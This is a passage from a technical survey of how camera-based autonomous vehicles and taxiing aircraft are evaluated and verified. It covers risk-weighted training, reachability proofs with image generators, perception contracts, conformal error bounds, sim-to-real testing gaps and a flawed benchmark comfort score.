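The planner-based score compares plans at a single moment. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, estimate what happens afterwards, and use the estimate in training. Their risk function $\rho(s, \epsilon)$ is the future cost of making the error $\epsilon$ in state $s$, given a fixed controller and typical perception errors from then on. It can be the average cost or, for more caution, the average over only the worst outcomes. They add it to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$, with a weight $\lambda$:

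$$\mathcal{L}_R(s, \hat s) = \mathcal{L}(s, \hat s) + \lambda\, \rho(s, \hat s - s)$$

Suppose a motor has to balance a pendulum upright, and the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum back the right way. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so an ordinary loss penalises them equally, but the risk function penalises the second more. With the risk term, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 out of 500 time steps, compared with 234 without it.

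The risk function can also guide the choice of training images. Each state gets the weight

$$w(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho(s, \epsilon) - \rho(s, 0)$$

which is the difference between the worst possible error and no error. Corso and colleagues used it for a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can avoid them. The highest weights went to states with just enough time left to avoid a collision. States in which a collision was certain either way got low weights, much as Dreossi and colleagues excluded such states from their search for failures. For a car, the cost should also include impact speed. At 30 mph, braking for a pedestrian 10 m ahead can't prevent the collision, but it lowers the impact speed to about 17 mph.

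The networks were tested in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would end in a near collision if the aircraft took no action. Choosing images by risk reduced near collisions by 33%, and adding the risk term to the loss brought the reduction to 37%. On a separate set of 1,000 images, recall rose only from 38% to 39%, and precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, from 78% to 79%. A developer looking only at those two scores would have had no reason to prefer the safer network. The size of the reduction may not carry over to real traffic, because each method had three training runs and the simulated aircraft flew in straight lines until one had to evade.

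*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites other ways to bring a system's safety requirements into training, either by building them directly into the loss function or by translating them into accuracy requirements for the network.

### Warning only about errors that matter

A car could also judge its errors while driving. Perception failures are too frequent for it to brake at every one, so Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed an alarm for the failures that threaten the current plan. Suppose the camera sees an empty road but the radar reports a car. The system predicts how the next few seconds could go in the scene it perceives and in the plausible alternative with the extra car. It then estimates

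$$R = \Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

where $A$ is the danger in the perceived scene, $B$ is the danger in the alternative, and $\theta$ is a threshold that most predictions for the perceived scene stay below. If the extra car is parked well out of the way, $B$ rarely exceeds the threshold and the alarm stays silent. If it is about to cross the planned path, $R$ is close to 1. The alarm goes off when the system is at least 90% confident that $R$ is above 0.9.

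In 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate perception failures, the alarm's F1 score was twice that of the best alternative. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of collisions the alarm warned of. The alarm went off an average of 4.72 seconds before a collision, enough time to stop from city speeds. One alternative assumed that other road users would try to hit the car, so it caught most of the dangerous cases but raised many false alarms.

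These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Antonante and colleagues created the alternative scenes by adding a little noise to the true positions and speeds, so the alarm received nearly correct information about what the car had missed. A real system would have to infer that information from conflicting sensor data.

### When better detection makes driving worse

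Correcting a harmless perception error gains nothing and may even do damage. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution versions of 34,149 images from 850 nuScenes scenes. They fed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller and compared its commands with the ones it would give for the true objects.

The higher resolution changed the braking score in only 2,893 images, or 8%, and made it worse in 47% of those. In one example, the sharper image let the detector find a bus it had previously missed. The bus was outside the car's path, so missing it had been harmless. But once the bus was detected, the system placed it inside the path, and the controller braked hard for no reason. Over all 850 scenes, the higher resolution reduced the total braking loss by 1.1%, but the interval ran from an 18% increase to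 a 17% reduction, so the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

These scores cover one decision at a time. Cong and Luong also let the car drive on for eight seconds in 70 cases where the choice of detections affected safety. The single-step score correctly predicted the safer choice in 57% of them (interval 41% to 73%), which isn't clearly better than chance.

### What happens when the planner changes

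The main objection to all these measures is that they depend on a particular planner or controller, so the same detector can get a different score after a software update. Cong and Luong found 79 images in which the higher resolution affected two driving systems, and in 40 of them it helped one and harmed the other. The share of harmless changes also varies between systems. On a smaller set of nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution affected the braking controller's score in 8% of images and a learned planner's in 61%. The braking controller has only three commands, so many changes in the detections leave its output the same, while the planner's predicted path can shift slightly with almost any change.

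Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, reply that this dependence isn't necessarily a drawback, but that it creates extra work, because engineers should first verify the planner thoroughly and then compare only scores from the same planner. How dangerous a perception error is also depends on how the car is controlled. In the stop-sign tests, gentler braking made the same detector's errors dangerous, so a score that ignored the controller would have been wrong for at least one of the two cars.

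A change to the planner or controller is easier to account for in evaluation than in training. After a planner update, a developer can recompute a detector's score from stored images. But a detector trained with the old controller's risk function may have learned to tolerate errors that the new controller can't handle, and correcting this requires retraining.

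## Can a system that steers by camera be proved safe?

Simulated drives can reveal crashes but can't rule them out. Researchers have produced safety proofs for systems that steer by camera, but each proof replaces the camera with something simpler. The proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as that replacement matches the camera.

### Why the camera gets in the way

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can get to. If $R_t$ is the set of states the vehicle could be in at step $t$, then

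$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x,\, g(p(c(x,e)))) \;:\; x \in R_t,\ e \in E \,\}$$

Here $c$, $p$, $g$ and $f$ are the camera, network, controller and dynamics, and $E$ is the set of all surroundings the proof has to cover. If none of these sets contains a failure, the vehicle is safe. Tools can rarely compute the sets exactly, so they compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If the larger sets contain no failure, the proof is complete. If one does, the result is "unknown", because the vehicle may be unable to reach the failure states in that set.

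The camera, $c$, is the obstacle to proving such a system safe. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter.

Researchers get around this in four main ways:

| Approach | What stands in for the camera | The guarantee holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | A network that draws images from the state | The generator can draw whatever the camera might record |
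| Geometric model | Equations for a known scene and lens | The real scene, light and lens match the equations |
| Perception contract | A limit on the estimation error | The network stays within the limit on every image |
| Statistical model | Error rates from sample images | Images in operation come from the same source as the sample |

### Drawing the images with a network

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator.

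This generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two random numbers that allow for other variation, such as how much of a dash in the centre line is visible. It draws greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, like the shrunken simulator images that the perception network takes as input. Katz and colleagues used a small perception network instead of Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet. They joined the generator to this network and the steering rule, so the verification tool only needs a range for each of the four numbers, as in the VNN-COMP taxiing tasks.

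They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each 17 cm wide and about half a degree high, and worked through them like this:

1. For each cell, a verification tool finds the lowest and highest steering commands that any state in the cell and any random numbers can produce.
2. The dynamics turn that range into a box containing every possible next state.
3. Every cell that the box touches counts as a possible next cell.
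4. A cell counts as possibly unsafe if it lies off the runway or if any of its possible next cells is possibly unsafe.

Repeating step 4 until nothing changes leaves the cells from which the aircraft certainly stays on the runway, whatever the generator produces. These cells cover every position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided starts on the runway are near its edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, and it probably couldn't turn in time from there. A second calculation began with all starts within 10 m of the centre line and 10° of the runway's direction. Within 16 seconds, the reachable states shrank to a small region around the line and stayed there.

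### How close are the generated images to real ones?

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues took each of its 10,000 training images $o_i$, recorded in state $s_i$, and calculated the distance to the nearest image that the generator $G$ can draw for that state:

$$d_i = \min_z \lVert o_i - G(z, s_i) \rVert$$

A distance of 1 is equivalent to one pixel changing from white to black, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image. The generator's recall is the share of images within a chosen distance. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The measure also revealed that a second generator, trained differently, left out large parts of the centre-line dashes.

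However, recall only compares the generator with its own training images. These all came from a flight simulator and show a single 200 m stretch of runway, starting about 300 m along it. In other simulations of taxiing systems, the aircraft left the runway because of a marking at the side or a crossing runway. If the training images contain no such features, the generator probably can't produce them and the proof doesn't cover them. Recall would still be just as high.

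The set of images the proof covers is also partly a choice. Katz and colleagues reduced the range of the two random numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because values near the ends produced strange artefacts. This removed images that no camera would take and barely affected recall. A wider range would have made the proof harder without making it more realistic.

Even a close match between generated and real images isn't enough, because a network can respond differently to two similar images. A proof of local robustness around the generated images would also cover real images that differ slightly from them. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with this kind of proof for small pixel changes.

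### Rounding errors that add up

The cell method works well for a taxiing aircraft but not for a braking car. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary one. They divided distances of 0 to 60 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s into a 100 by 100 grid of cells, with the controller acting 20 times a second. When they analysed one control step at a time, they couldn't prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is almost 60 m away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s.

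Even with the brake off, the car in this model slows by 2.53 m/s², so from 0.3 m/s it stops within three steps and about 3 cm. But if the car starts at the near edge of its cell, it crosses into the next cell after one step. The method then counts every state in that cell as reachable, including the near edge and the full 0.3 m/s. This error repeats at each step, so in the calculation the car advances one cell per step without slowing down and hits the obstacle after about 100 steps.

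Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining two or three steps of the loop into one larger network, so that rounding happens less often. They proved 384 cells safe with two steps joined and 2,669 with three. Simulations had found crashes in 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three steps made the network too slow to analyse.

Limiting the controller to 10 actions a second made the system easier to prove safe. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the car moves further between roundings. But the system also became slightly less safe, with the number of cells with simulated crashes rising by 1.7%.

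### Results from 2026

On the same braking problem, with the same greyscale generator, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* proves 6,536 of the 10,000 cells safe and finds a crash in the other 3,464. Over half of the proofs needed backward analysis, which starts from the crash and works out which earlier states could lead to it. The calculation took 1,043 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and 99% of that time was spent on cells that Cai and colleagues' method had left undecided.

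Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe mainly because of the car's braking limit, not its camera. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so no controller could prevent a crash if the car starts at speed $v$ and a distance below $v^2/(2 \times 7.93)$. Those starts make up about 32% of the grid, while 35% of cells contain a crash. Part of the difference comes from counting a whole cell as unsafe if any start in it fails.

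For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the same study trained a new generator whose extra input is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, instead of random numbers. A proof for that range therefore means that the car stops safely whatever the height of the sun, but it doesn't cover rain or a dirty lens. After 550 GPU-hours, the method had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. The remaining 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the researchers hadn't analysed them yet.

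On test images, this generator scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and an earlier colour GAN scored 0.49. The comparison favours the new generator because it was given the sun's height for each test image and the GAN was not. According to the study, there is no formal guarantee that either generator's images match a camera's.

The colour results are for a fairly simple perception network. More accurate networks can be much harder to verify, as a test with a budget of 10 GPU-hours each showed:

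| Perception network | Parameters | Mean distance error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Full-size attention network | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

A developer who wanted the most complete proof would choose the convolutional network, although its distance estimates are less than half as accurate.

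*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* takes a different approach and removes the random numbers altogether. Because they have no physical meaning, a cautious tester gives them a wide range, and the tool then has to consider images that the camera would never produce. Training rewards the generator for getting the same reaction from the controller as the real image does:

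$$\min_{\hat P}\ \mathbb{E}_s \lVert C(\hat P(s)) - C(P(s)) \rVert$$

Here $P$ is the camera, $\hat P$ the generator and $C$ the controller network. To find which pixels matter, the researchers covered one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the controller's action changed. Errors in the patches that matter then count more when the generator is trained. This lets a small generator use its capacity for the obstacle instead of the sky, but a new controller may rely on other parts of the image and need a new generator.

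The method also chooses how to divide cells that it can't decide. If simulations suggest that a cell contains both safe and unsafe starts, it splits the cell along the likely boundary. If the cell seems all safe or all unsafe, it splits the cell along the state variable that most affects the controller's actions. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, this reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18%. The proof doesn't cover variation in light or weather, because each state has only one image.

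### Calculating the image from geometry

For a simple enough scene, the camera does have a formula. Consider a pinhole camera at height $h$ above flat, dark ground with a white line of width $w$. The camera points straight along the line and is $x$ metres to the right of it. A pixel $u$ columns right of the image's centre and $v$ rows below the horizon shows a point on the ground $uh/v$ metres to the camera's right. The pixel is therefore white exactly when

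$$\left| x + \frac{uh}{v} \right| \le \frac{w}{2}$$

With the camera 2 m up, a pixel 20 columns to the right and 40 rows down shows the ground 1 m to the right. If the line is 0.3 m wide, this pixel is white while the camera is between 0.85 and 1.15 m to the left of the line's center, and dark otherwise.

As the camera moves sideways, each pixel changes at most twice. A 128-pixel image therefore changes at most 256 times and has at most 257 versions. Running the network on each version gives its exact output for every camera position, without a generator.

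Cleaveland and colleagues cite detailed models of this type by Habeeb and colleagues (2023, 2024) for cars that follow a road and by Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) for landing aircraft. They add that such models are hard to extend to visually complex scenes. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a related study that groups positions by the controller's action and proves that a vehicle's path through a given three-dimensional scene is safe. The proof covers one scene, one set of conditions and one camera model.

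The formula above leaves out the aircraft's heading, shadows, worn paint and skid marks. Engineers could add some of these, but each needs its own equation and makes the calculation longer. Geometric models therefore suit places built to a standard, such as runways, better than streets. Where the scene matches the equations, the guarantee is easier to interpret than one based on a generator, because an engineer can check the camera's height and the line's width with a tape measure.

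### Deriving a requirement for the network

A perception contract avoids describing images by limiting the network's estimation error instead.

Take the vehicle that drifts 0.02 m to the right at each step while its controller corrects 0.2 of the estimated offset. Suppose every estimate is within 0.5 m of the truth, so that $z_t = x_t + e_t$ with $|e_t| \le 0.5$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.02 - 0.2(x_t + e_t) = 0.8\,x_t + 0.02 - 0.2\,e_t$$

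If the vehicle is within 0.6 m of the line, its next position is at most

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.60 \text{ m}$$

and at least

$$-0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.02 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.56 \text{ m}$$

The vehicle is still within 0.6 m of the line, so the same argument applies to every later step. A vehicle that starts within 0.6 m of the line therefore stays within that distance.

The proof holds for any pattern of errors, whether they all push the same way, alternate, or come in long runs when the sun is low. Testers can also use it to determine which images to check, namely those taken within 0.6 m of the line.

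Checking the network alone can therefore establish that the vehicle is safe, if the pass mark comes from an analysis of the closed loop. The network that always outputs 0 m did well on recordings made 0.1 m from the line, but that test did not come from such an analysis. When the vehicle is 0.6 m from the line, the network's error is 0.6 m, which breaks the contract.

The same calculation works for other limits. If the error never exceeds $E$, the vehicle stays within $0.1 + E$ metres of the line. It could stay within a taxiway's 8 m limit even with errors of 7.9 m. The contract can allow errors this large because the imaginary vehicle can move directly sideways. An aircraft has to turn first, so its contract would need to be stricter and include the heading.

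The error limit can vary from place to place. Hsieh and colleagues (2022), cited by Cleaveland and colleagues, represent perception with piecewise linear functions of the state, each giving a set of possible estimates. A contract of this kind can allow larger errors where the vehicle has more room.

Watson and colleagues point out that contracts can't quantify how safe a system is when the network breaks them. Suppose the drifting vehicle is at 0.6 m and one estimate is wrong by 2 m. At worst, the vehicle moves to 0.9 m and then gradually returns towards 0.6 m. That would be harmless on a taxiway, but the proof no longer applies.

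Someone also has to show that the network satisfies the contract. A low average error isn't enough, because the error on the worst image could still be large. Proving a limit on the error for every possible image again requires a generator or a geometric model. The alternative is to accept a limit that holds with high probability.

### From a sample of errors to a bound

Conformal prediction is a simple way to get such a limit. A tester collects $n$ images, sorts the network's errors from smallest to largest, and takes the error in position

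$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the bound, where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same source as the sample, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

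A contract requires the bound to hold at every step. Suppose the bound has a 95% chance of holding at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance that it holds for 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving at ten images a second, is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. The vehicle might still be safe much more often than that, since many violations of the bound do no harm, but the contract can't be used to prove it.

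The simplest remedy is a stricter bound. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the chances of failure over 100 steps add up to at most 5%, whether or not the steps are independent. This requires at least 1,999 sample images, and with exactly that number, the bound is the largest error among them. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps and would need about 120,000 images. The bound also usually grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, and may exceed what the controller can tolerate.

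A guarantee based on sampled images assumes that the vehicle will meet images from the same distribution. The vehicle's own steering can change that distribution, and sampling more images doesn't correct for this induced shift. Testers can avoid the problem by sampling whole drives and recording the largest error in each. Nineteen drives are enough for a 95% bound on the largest error in the next drive, provided that drive is as long and uses the same network and controller. But these drives are closed-loop tests, so testers lose the convenience of checking the network alone.

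A bound that depends on the state partly addresses the shift. The tester divides the positions into regions and calculates a separate bound for each. Suppose the bound is 0.5 m within 1 m of the line and 2 m further out. A single bound for all positions would have to be 2 m, which only shows that the drifting vehicle stays within 2.1 m. With separate bounds, a vehicle that starts within 0.6 m of the line stays within 0.6 m, so it never reaches the region with larger errors. However, every region needs its own sample, and the sampled images in each region still have to resemble those in operation.

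### Intervals instead of exact error rates

Cleaveland and colleagues keep the error rates in the model instead of reducing them to a limit. Their example is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle only when its detector reports one. As in the earlier models of the taxiing system, they divide the states into bins and measure how often the network gives each answer, but they allow a range of detection probabilities in each bin. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model whose probabilities can lie anywhere within given intervals.

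Each interval takes two stages to calculate. The first allows for the limited number of images. For 95% confidence in a model with $|S|$ bins, each bin's interval needs a confidence level of $1 - 0.05/|S|$. The second stage allows for changes in the detector's performance within a bin, since it works better at the bin's near end than at the far end. This stage fits a smooth curve to all the detections and widens each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

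The second stage matters, as one of their tests shows. In it, an artificial detector finds the obstacle at distance $d$ with probability

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.1(d-35)}}$$

The true detection probability is 62% at 30 m and 50% at 35 m. Suppose the bin between these distances is one of ten and holds 1,000 images, with 562 detections. The first stage gives an interval of about 52% to 61%, which excludes the true probability at both ends of the bin. The true probability changes by 12 percentage points across the bin, so the second stage widens the interval to about 40% to 73%.

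Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer images. With fifty 1 m bins of 200 images each, the first stage gives a range of about 49% to 72% for the bin starting at 30 m, and the second stage widens it by only 2 percentage points on each side.

A model checker then finds which probabilities within the intervals make a collision most likely and which make it least likely. If the car is safe when it detects the obstacle at least once in two steps, and each step has a detection probability between 40% and 73%, its chance of being safe is between $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ and $1 - 0.27^2 = 93\%$.

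### A braking test in simulation

Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method with YOLO11, a widely used detector, in CARLA. They drove towards a red Toyota Prius 500 times at a steady 6 m/s to collect 181,000 detection results at known distances. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs, each starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, so it was safe in 34%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 38%.

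They compared this measured rate with the predictions of four models built from the 181,000 results:

| Model of the detector | Did its prediction contain the measured safety rate? |
|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | At every bin width |
| Intervals without widening | Only with narrow bins |
| Intervals from the fitted curve alone | Not with narrow bins |
| Measured rates as exact probabilities | Never |

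The model with exact probabilities follows Badithela and colleagues (2023). A developer using it would have been wrong about the system's safety at every bin width, even with 181,000 detection results. The researchers who designed the competing method made this comparison, which covers one detector, one obstacle and one starting condition.

The full method has limits too, because its proof assumes that the detection probability changes no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their tests, but leave a theoretical investigation to later work. Like the taxiing models, the method's model makes a new random draw at every step, so it doesn't represent long runs of misses.

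Another concern is that the researchers recorded the detections at 6 m/s, but the test began at 20 m/s and involved braking. Their model assumes that only distance affects detection. On a real car, higher speed can blur the image and hard braking tips the camera downwards, so recordings made at one speed may not apply at another. The predictions held in this test, but that could be partly because the intervals were wide enough to cover the difference.

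A correct interval doesn't make the car safe. Here the interval contained the true safety rate, but that rate was 34%, which no developer would accept. Wide intervals can also be uninformative. In the tests with the artificial detector, the method's predictions contained the true rate at every bin width but were very conservative when the bins were wide.

### How large are the systems?

The proofs based on image generators still deal with very small images. Each colour image in the braking problem contains 3,072 numbers, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* gives 96 by 96 greyscale pixels, or 9,216 numbers, as an example size. By comparison, each input image for Boeing's TaxiNet contains 216,000 numbers.

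The number of state variables limits these proofs just as seriously, as it did the maps of failures. The braking problem has two, distance and speed. Adding a third with 100 possible values would increase the computation from 1,043 GPU-hours to about 12 years on one GPU, if each cell took as long as before. The cart-and-pole study handles four variables, but it covers only one fixed appearance and leaves 8% of the starting states undecided.

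Statistical models can handle much larger networks because they use only the networks' outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed the full-size TaxiNet this way, and Cleaveland and colleagues did the same for YOLO11. Their vehicle models still have only two state variables, and the only other vehicle in the braking studies is parked.

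## What can closed-loop tests miss?

Most closed-loop tests take place in a simulator. Their results depend on how the simulator draws the scene, how other road users behave, how the benchmark scores a drive, and how many drives the testers run. Any of these can hide a real failure or produce one that wouldn't happen on the road.

### A model car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared simulated and real driving using a 1:16-scale model car. The car followed an 11 m track at up to 5 km/h, and its digital twin followed a copy of the track in a simulator with the same camera settings. The researchers trained three steering networks twice, once on images from each environment, and all six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

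On these laps, the steering angles of the real and simulated cars were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because its images were noisier and its wheels took time to respond. An engineer who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator matched reality.

The researchers then distorted the images while the cars drove, using 19 effects such as blur and fog at five strengths. Of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, 58% led to equally severe failures in both environments, 27% to worse failures on the real car, and 15% to worse failures in simulation. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour caused some of the largest mismatches. With these effects, two of the networks completed 13 of 30 laps cleanly in simulation but 2 of 30 on the real track.

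Adversarial patterns, which attackers calculate to push the steering in one direction, worked better in simulation than in the real world. With these patterns, one network failed on 8 of 12 simulated laps but on no real laps.

Of 86 distorted laps that went well in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. The networks' uncertainty helped predict which laps would fail. Stocco and colleagues measured this uncertainty by running each image through a network several times with random neurons switched off and recording how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain laps on the real track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

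Because each environment had its own trained networks, some of the mismatch may come from the training and not from the simulator.

### Streets rebuilt from recordings

Simulators that rebuild recorded streets, like the one Lin and colleagues used, often rely on Gaussian splatting. This method represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images.

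Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, tested this with a full-size Volkswagen on a 450 m residential street in Munich. A network steered while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h:

| | Real street | Rebuilt images | Ordinary simulator images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Route covered | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |
| Path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67% | Not reported |
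| Average steering jitter | 1.17 rad/s | 0.87 rad/s | Not reported |

The ordinary simulator would have led engineers to reject a network that could drive this street. Tests with the rebuilt images correctly showed that the network could drive it, but did not reproduce the car's path accurately. When the simulated car left the corridor, it was outside by about half a metre on average, which could determine whether it hits a parked car.

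Other rebuilt scenes also make a planner look somewhat worse than it is. *DecoupleGS* (2026) ran UniAD on real images and on four simulators' images of the same drives. Its path error was 0.76 m on the real images and 0.82 to 1.15 m on the simulated ones. The test was open-loop, so it measured only the effect of the images.

### Generated video

A video-generating model can fill in parts of a street that the camera never recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that generates each new stretch of video from the previous images, a text description, and a map of the lanes and road users. Far from the recorded route, its videos were much closer to real footage than those from a rebuilt scene, by a standard measure of video realism.

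That measure compares the general look of two sets of videos, so a generated video can score well even if it shows a parked car that was never there. The videos also got less realistic during 20-second runs, as their distance from real footage rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

NVIDIA's researchers also ran four driving systems in both kinds of simulator on 501 scenes. Both simulators ranked the systems in the same order by number of incidents. Three of the four systems were the same network with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict, which weakens this evidence. The comparison also included no real car. The researchers treat the rebuilt scenes as a good substitute for reality because they counted only incidents within 4 m of the recorded path.

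The generator also produces video in blocks, so the systems under test could plan only once every 0.53 seconds, compared with once every 0.1 seconds in another of the researchers' tests. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 m in 0.53 seconds.

Companies make stronger claims. Wayve, a self-driving software developer, says early studies show that tests with its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving, but this is the company's own assessment, reported by Autonomous Vehicle International.

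### Correcting a simulator with real drives

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if engineers measure how far off it is. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine $n$ scenarios that have both a real result $F$ and a simulated result $G$ with $k$ scenarios that have only a simulated result $G'$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

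With $\beta = 1$, the first term is the average gap between reality and simulation, and the second is the average simulated result. Suppose a car stays 2.0 m from other vehicles on average in 10,000 simulated scenarios. In another 100 scenarios with both real and simulated results, the real distance averages 0.3 m less than the simulated one. The estimated average distance in real driving is then $2.0 - 0.3 = 1.7$ m.

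The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the real and simulated results. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

times what it would be with the real drives alone. If the correlation is 0.9, the 100 real drives are worth about 500. If it is 0.5, they are worth only about 130.

*X4Val* (2026) uses open-loop scores in a similar way. A planner's error on a recording can be computed without simulation and helps estimate how far the planner will stray in a closed-loop run. Open-loop scores can therefore reduce the computation needed for closed-loop testing, even where they can't replace it. But these methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say that rare, extreme outcomes need separate attention.

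### Traffic that reacts

Making a simulator's images more realistic doesn't make its traffic behave more realistically. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* draws other road users at the positions given in its map, and their paths can come from a recording. Lin and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic in most of their tests, and in ten scenes they added aggressive road users.

The simplest reactive drivers follow a formula. In the widely used Intelligent Driver Model, a car with speed $v$ and a gap $s$ to the car ahead accelerates by

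$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver wants, $s^*$ the gap the driver wants, $s_0$ the smallest acceptable gap, $T$ the preferred time gap, and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the cars are closing. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the driver's normal acceleration and braking.

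Suppose the test car pulls out at 12 m/s, 30 m ahead of a car travelling at its preferred 15 m/s. If the rear car replays a recording at constant speed, it hits the test car after ten seconds. If it instead follows the formula with $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s², it has a desired gap of 40 m and brakes gently at 1.8 m/s². Reducing $T$ to 0.5 s lowers the braking to 0.7 m/s².

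Replayed traffic can be too harsh on the test car, while formula-driven traffic can be too forgiving because its simulated drivers always notice the car ahead. A planner that forces its way into small gaps might pass every test with these drivers and then meet a real driver who is looking at a phone.

Learned traffic models are trained on recorded driving to predict each road user's next move. Developers can check them against recordings held out of training, either by comparing the spread of speeds, gaps and near misses or by calculating the probability the model assigned to what people actually did. However, the people in those recordings were mostly reacting to human drivers, so the recordings contain few examples of how people respond to a car that brakes for a shadow. A model can match the recordings well and still get that response wrong.

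The choice of traffic model can affect a comparison between planners. In a separate test on 574 scenes, a driving network built from *NVIDIA OmniDreams* collided in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for an older network. A drop in rear collisions accounts for 2.3 of the 2.7 percentage points of improvement, and these collisions depend heavily on how the cars behind react. Repeating such a test with careful, impatient and inattentive drivers would show whether the same planner still does better.

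### A comfort score that rewards standing still

A benchmark can score a drive wrongly even if its simulated images and traffic are perfect. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still.

The benchmark splits each drive into one-second segments. A segment counts as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) all stay within limits taken from human driving. A stationary car is always within these limits, so every segment a car spends stuck counts as comfortable.

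Errors in the code made this worse, causing nearly every segment in which the car moved to fail. The code is written for ten measurements a second, but the simulator records twenty, which doubles the calculated jerk. The code also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates appear about 57 times too high.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the code and divided each route into 100 parts of equal length, so that a stationary car earns nothing:

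| System | Time standing still | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 25% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| Orion | 23% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

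Orion moves from seventh place to first, and VAD drops from first to fifth. Fixing only the code lowers the correlation between comfort and time standing still from 0.97 to 0.66. Also using distance in the score lowers it to 0.06.

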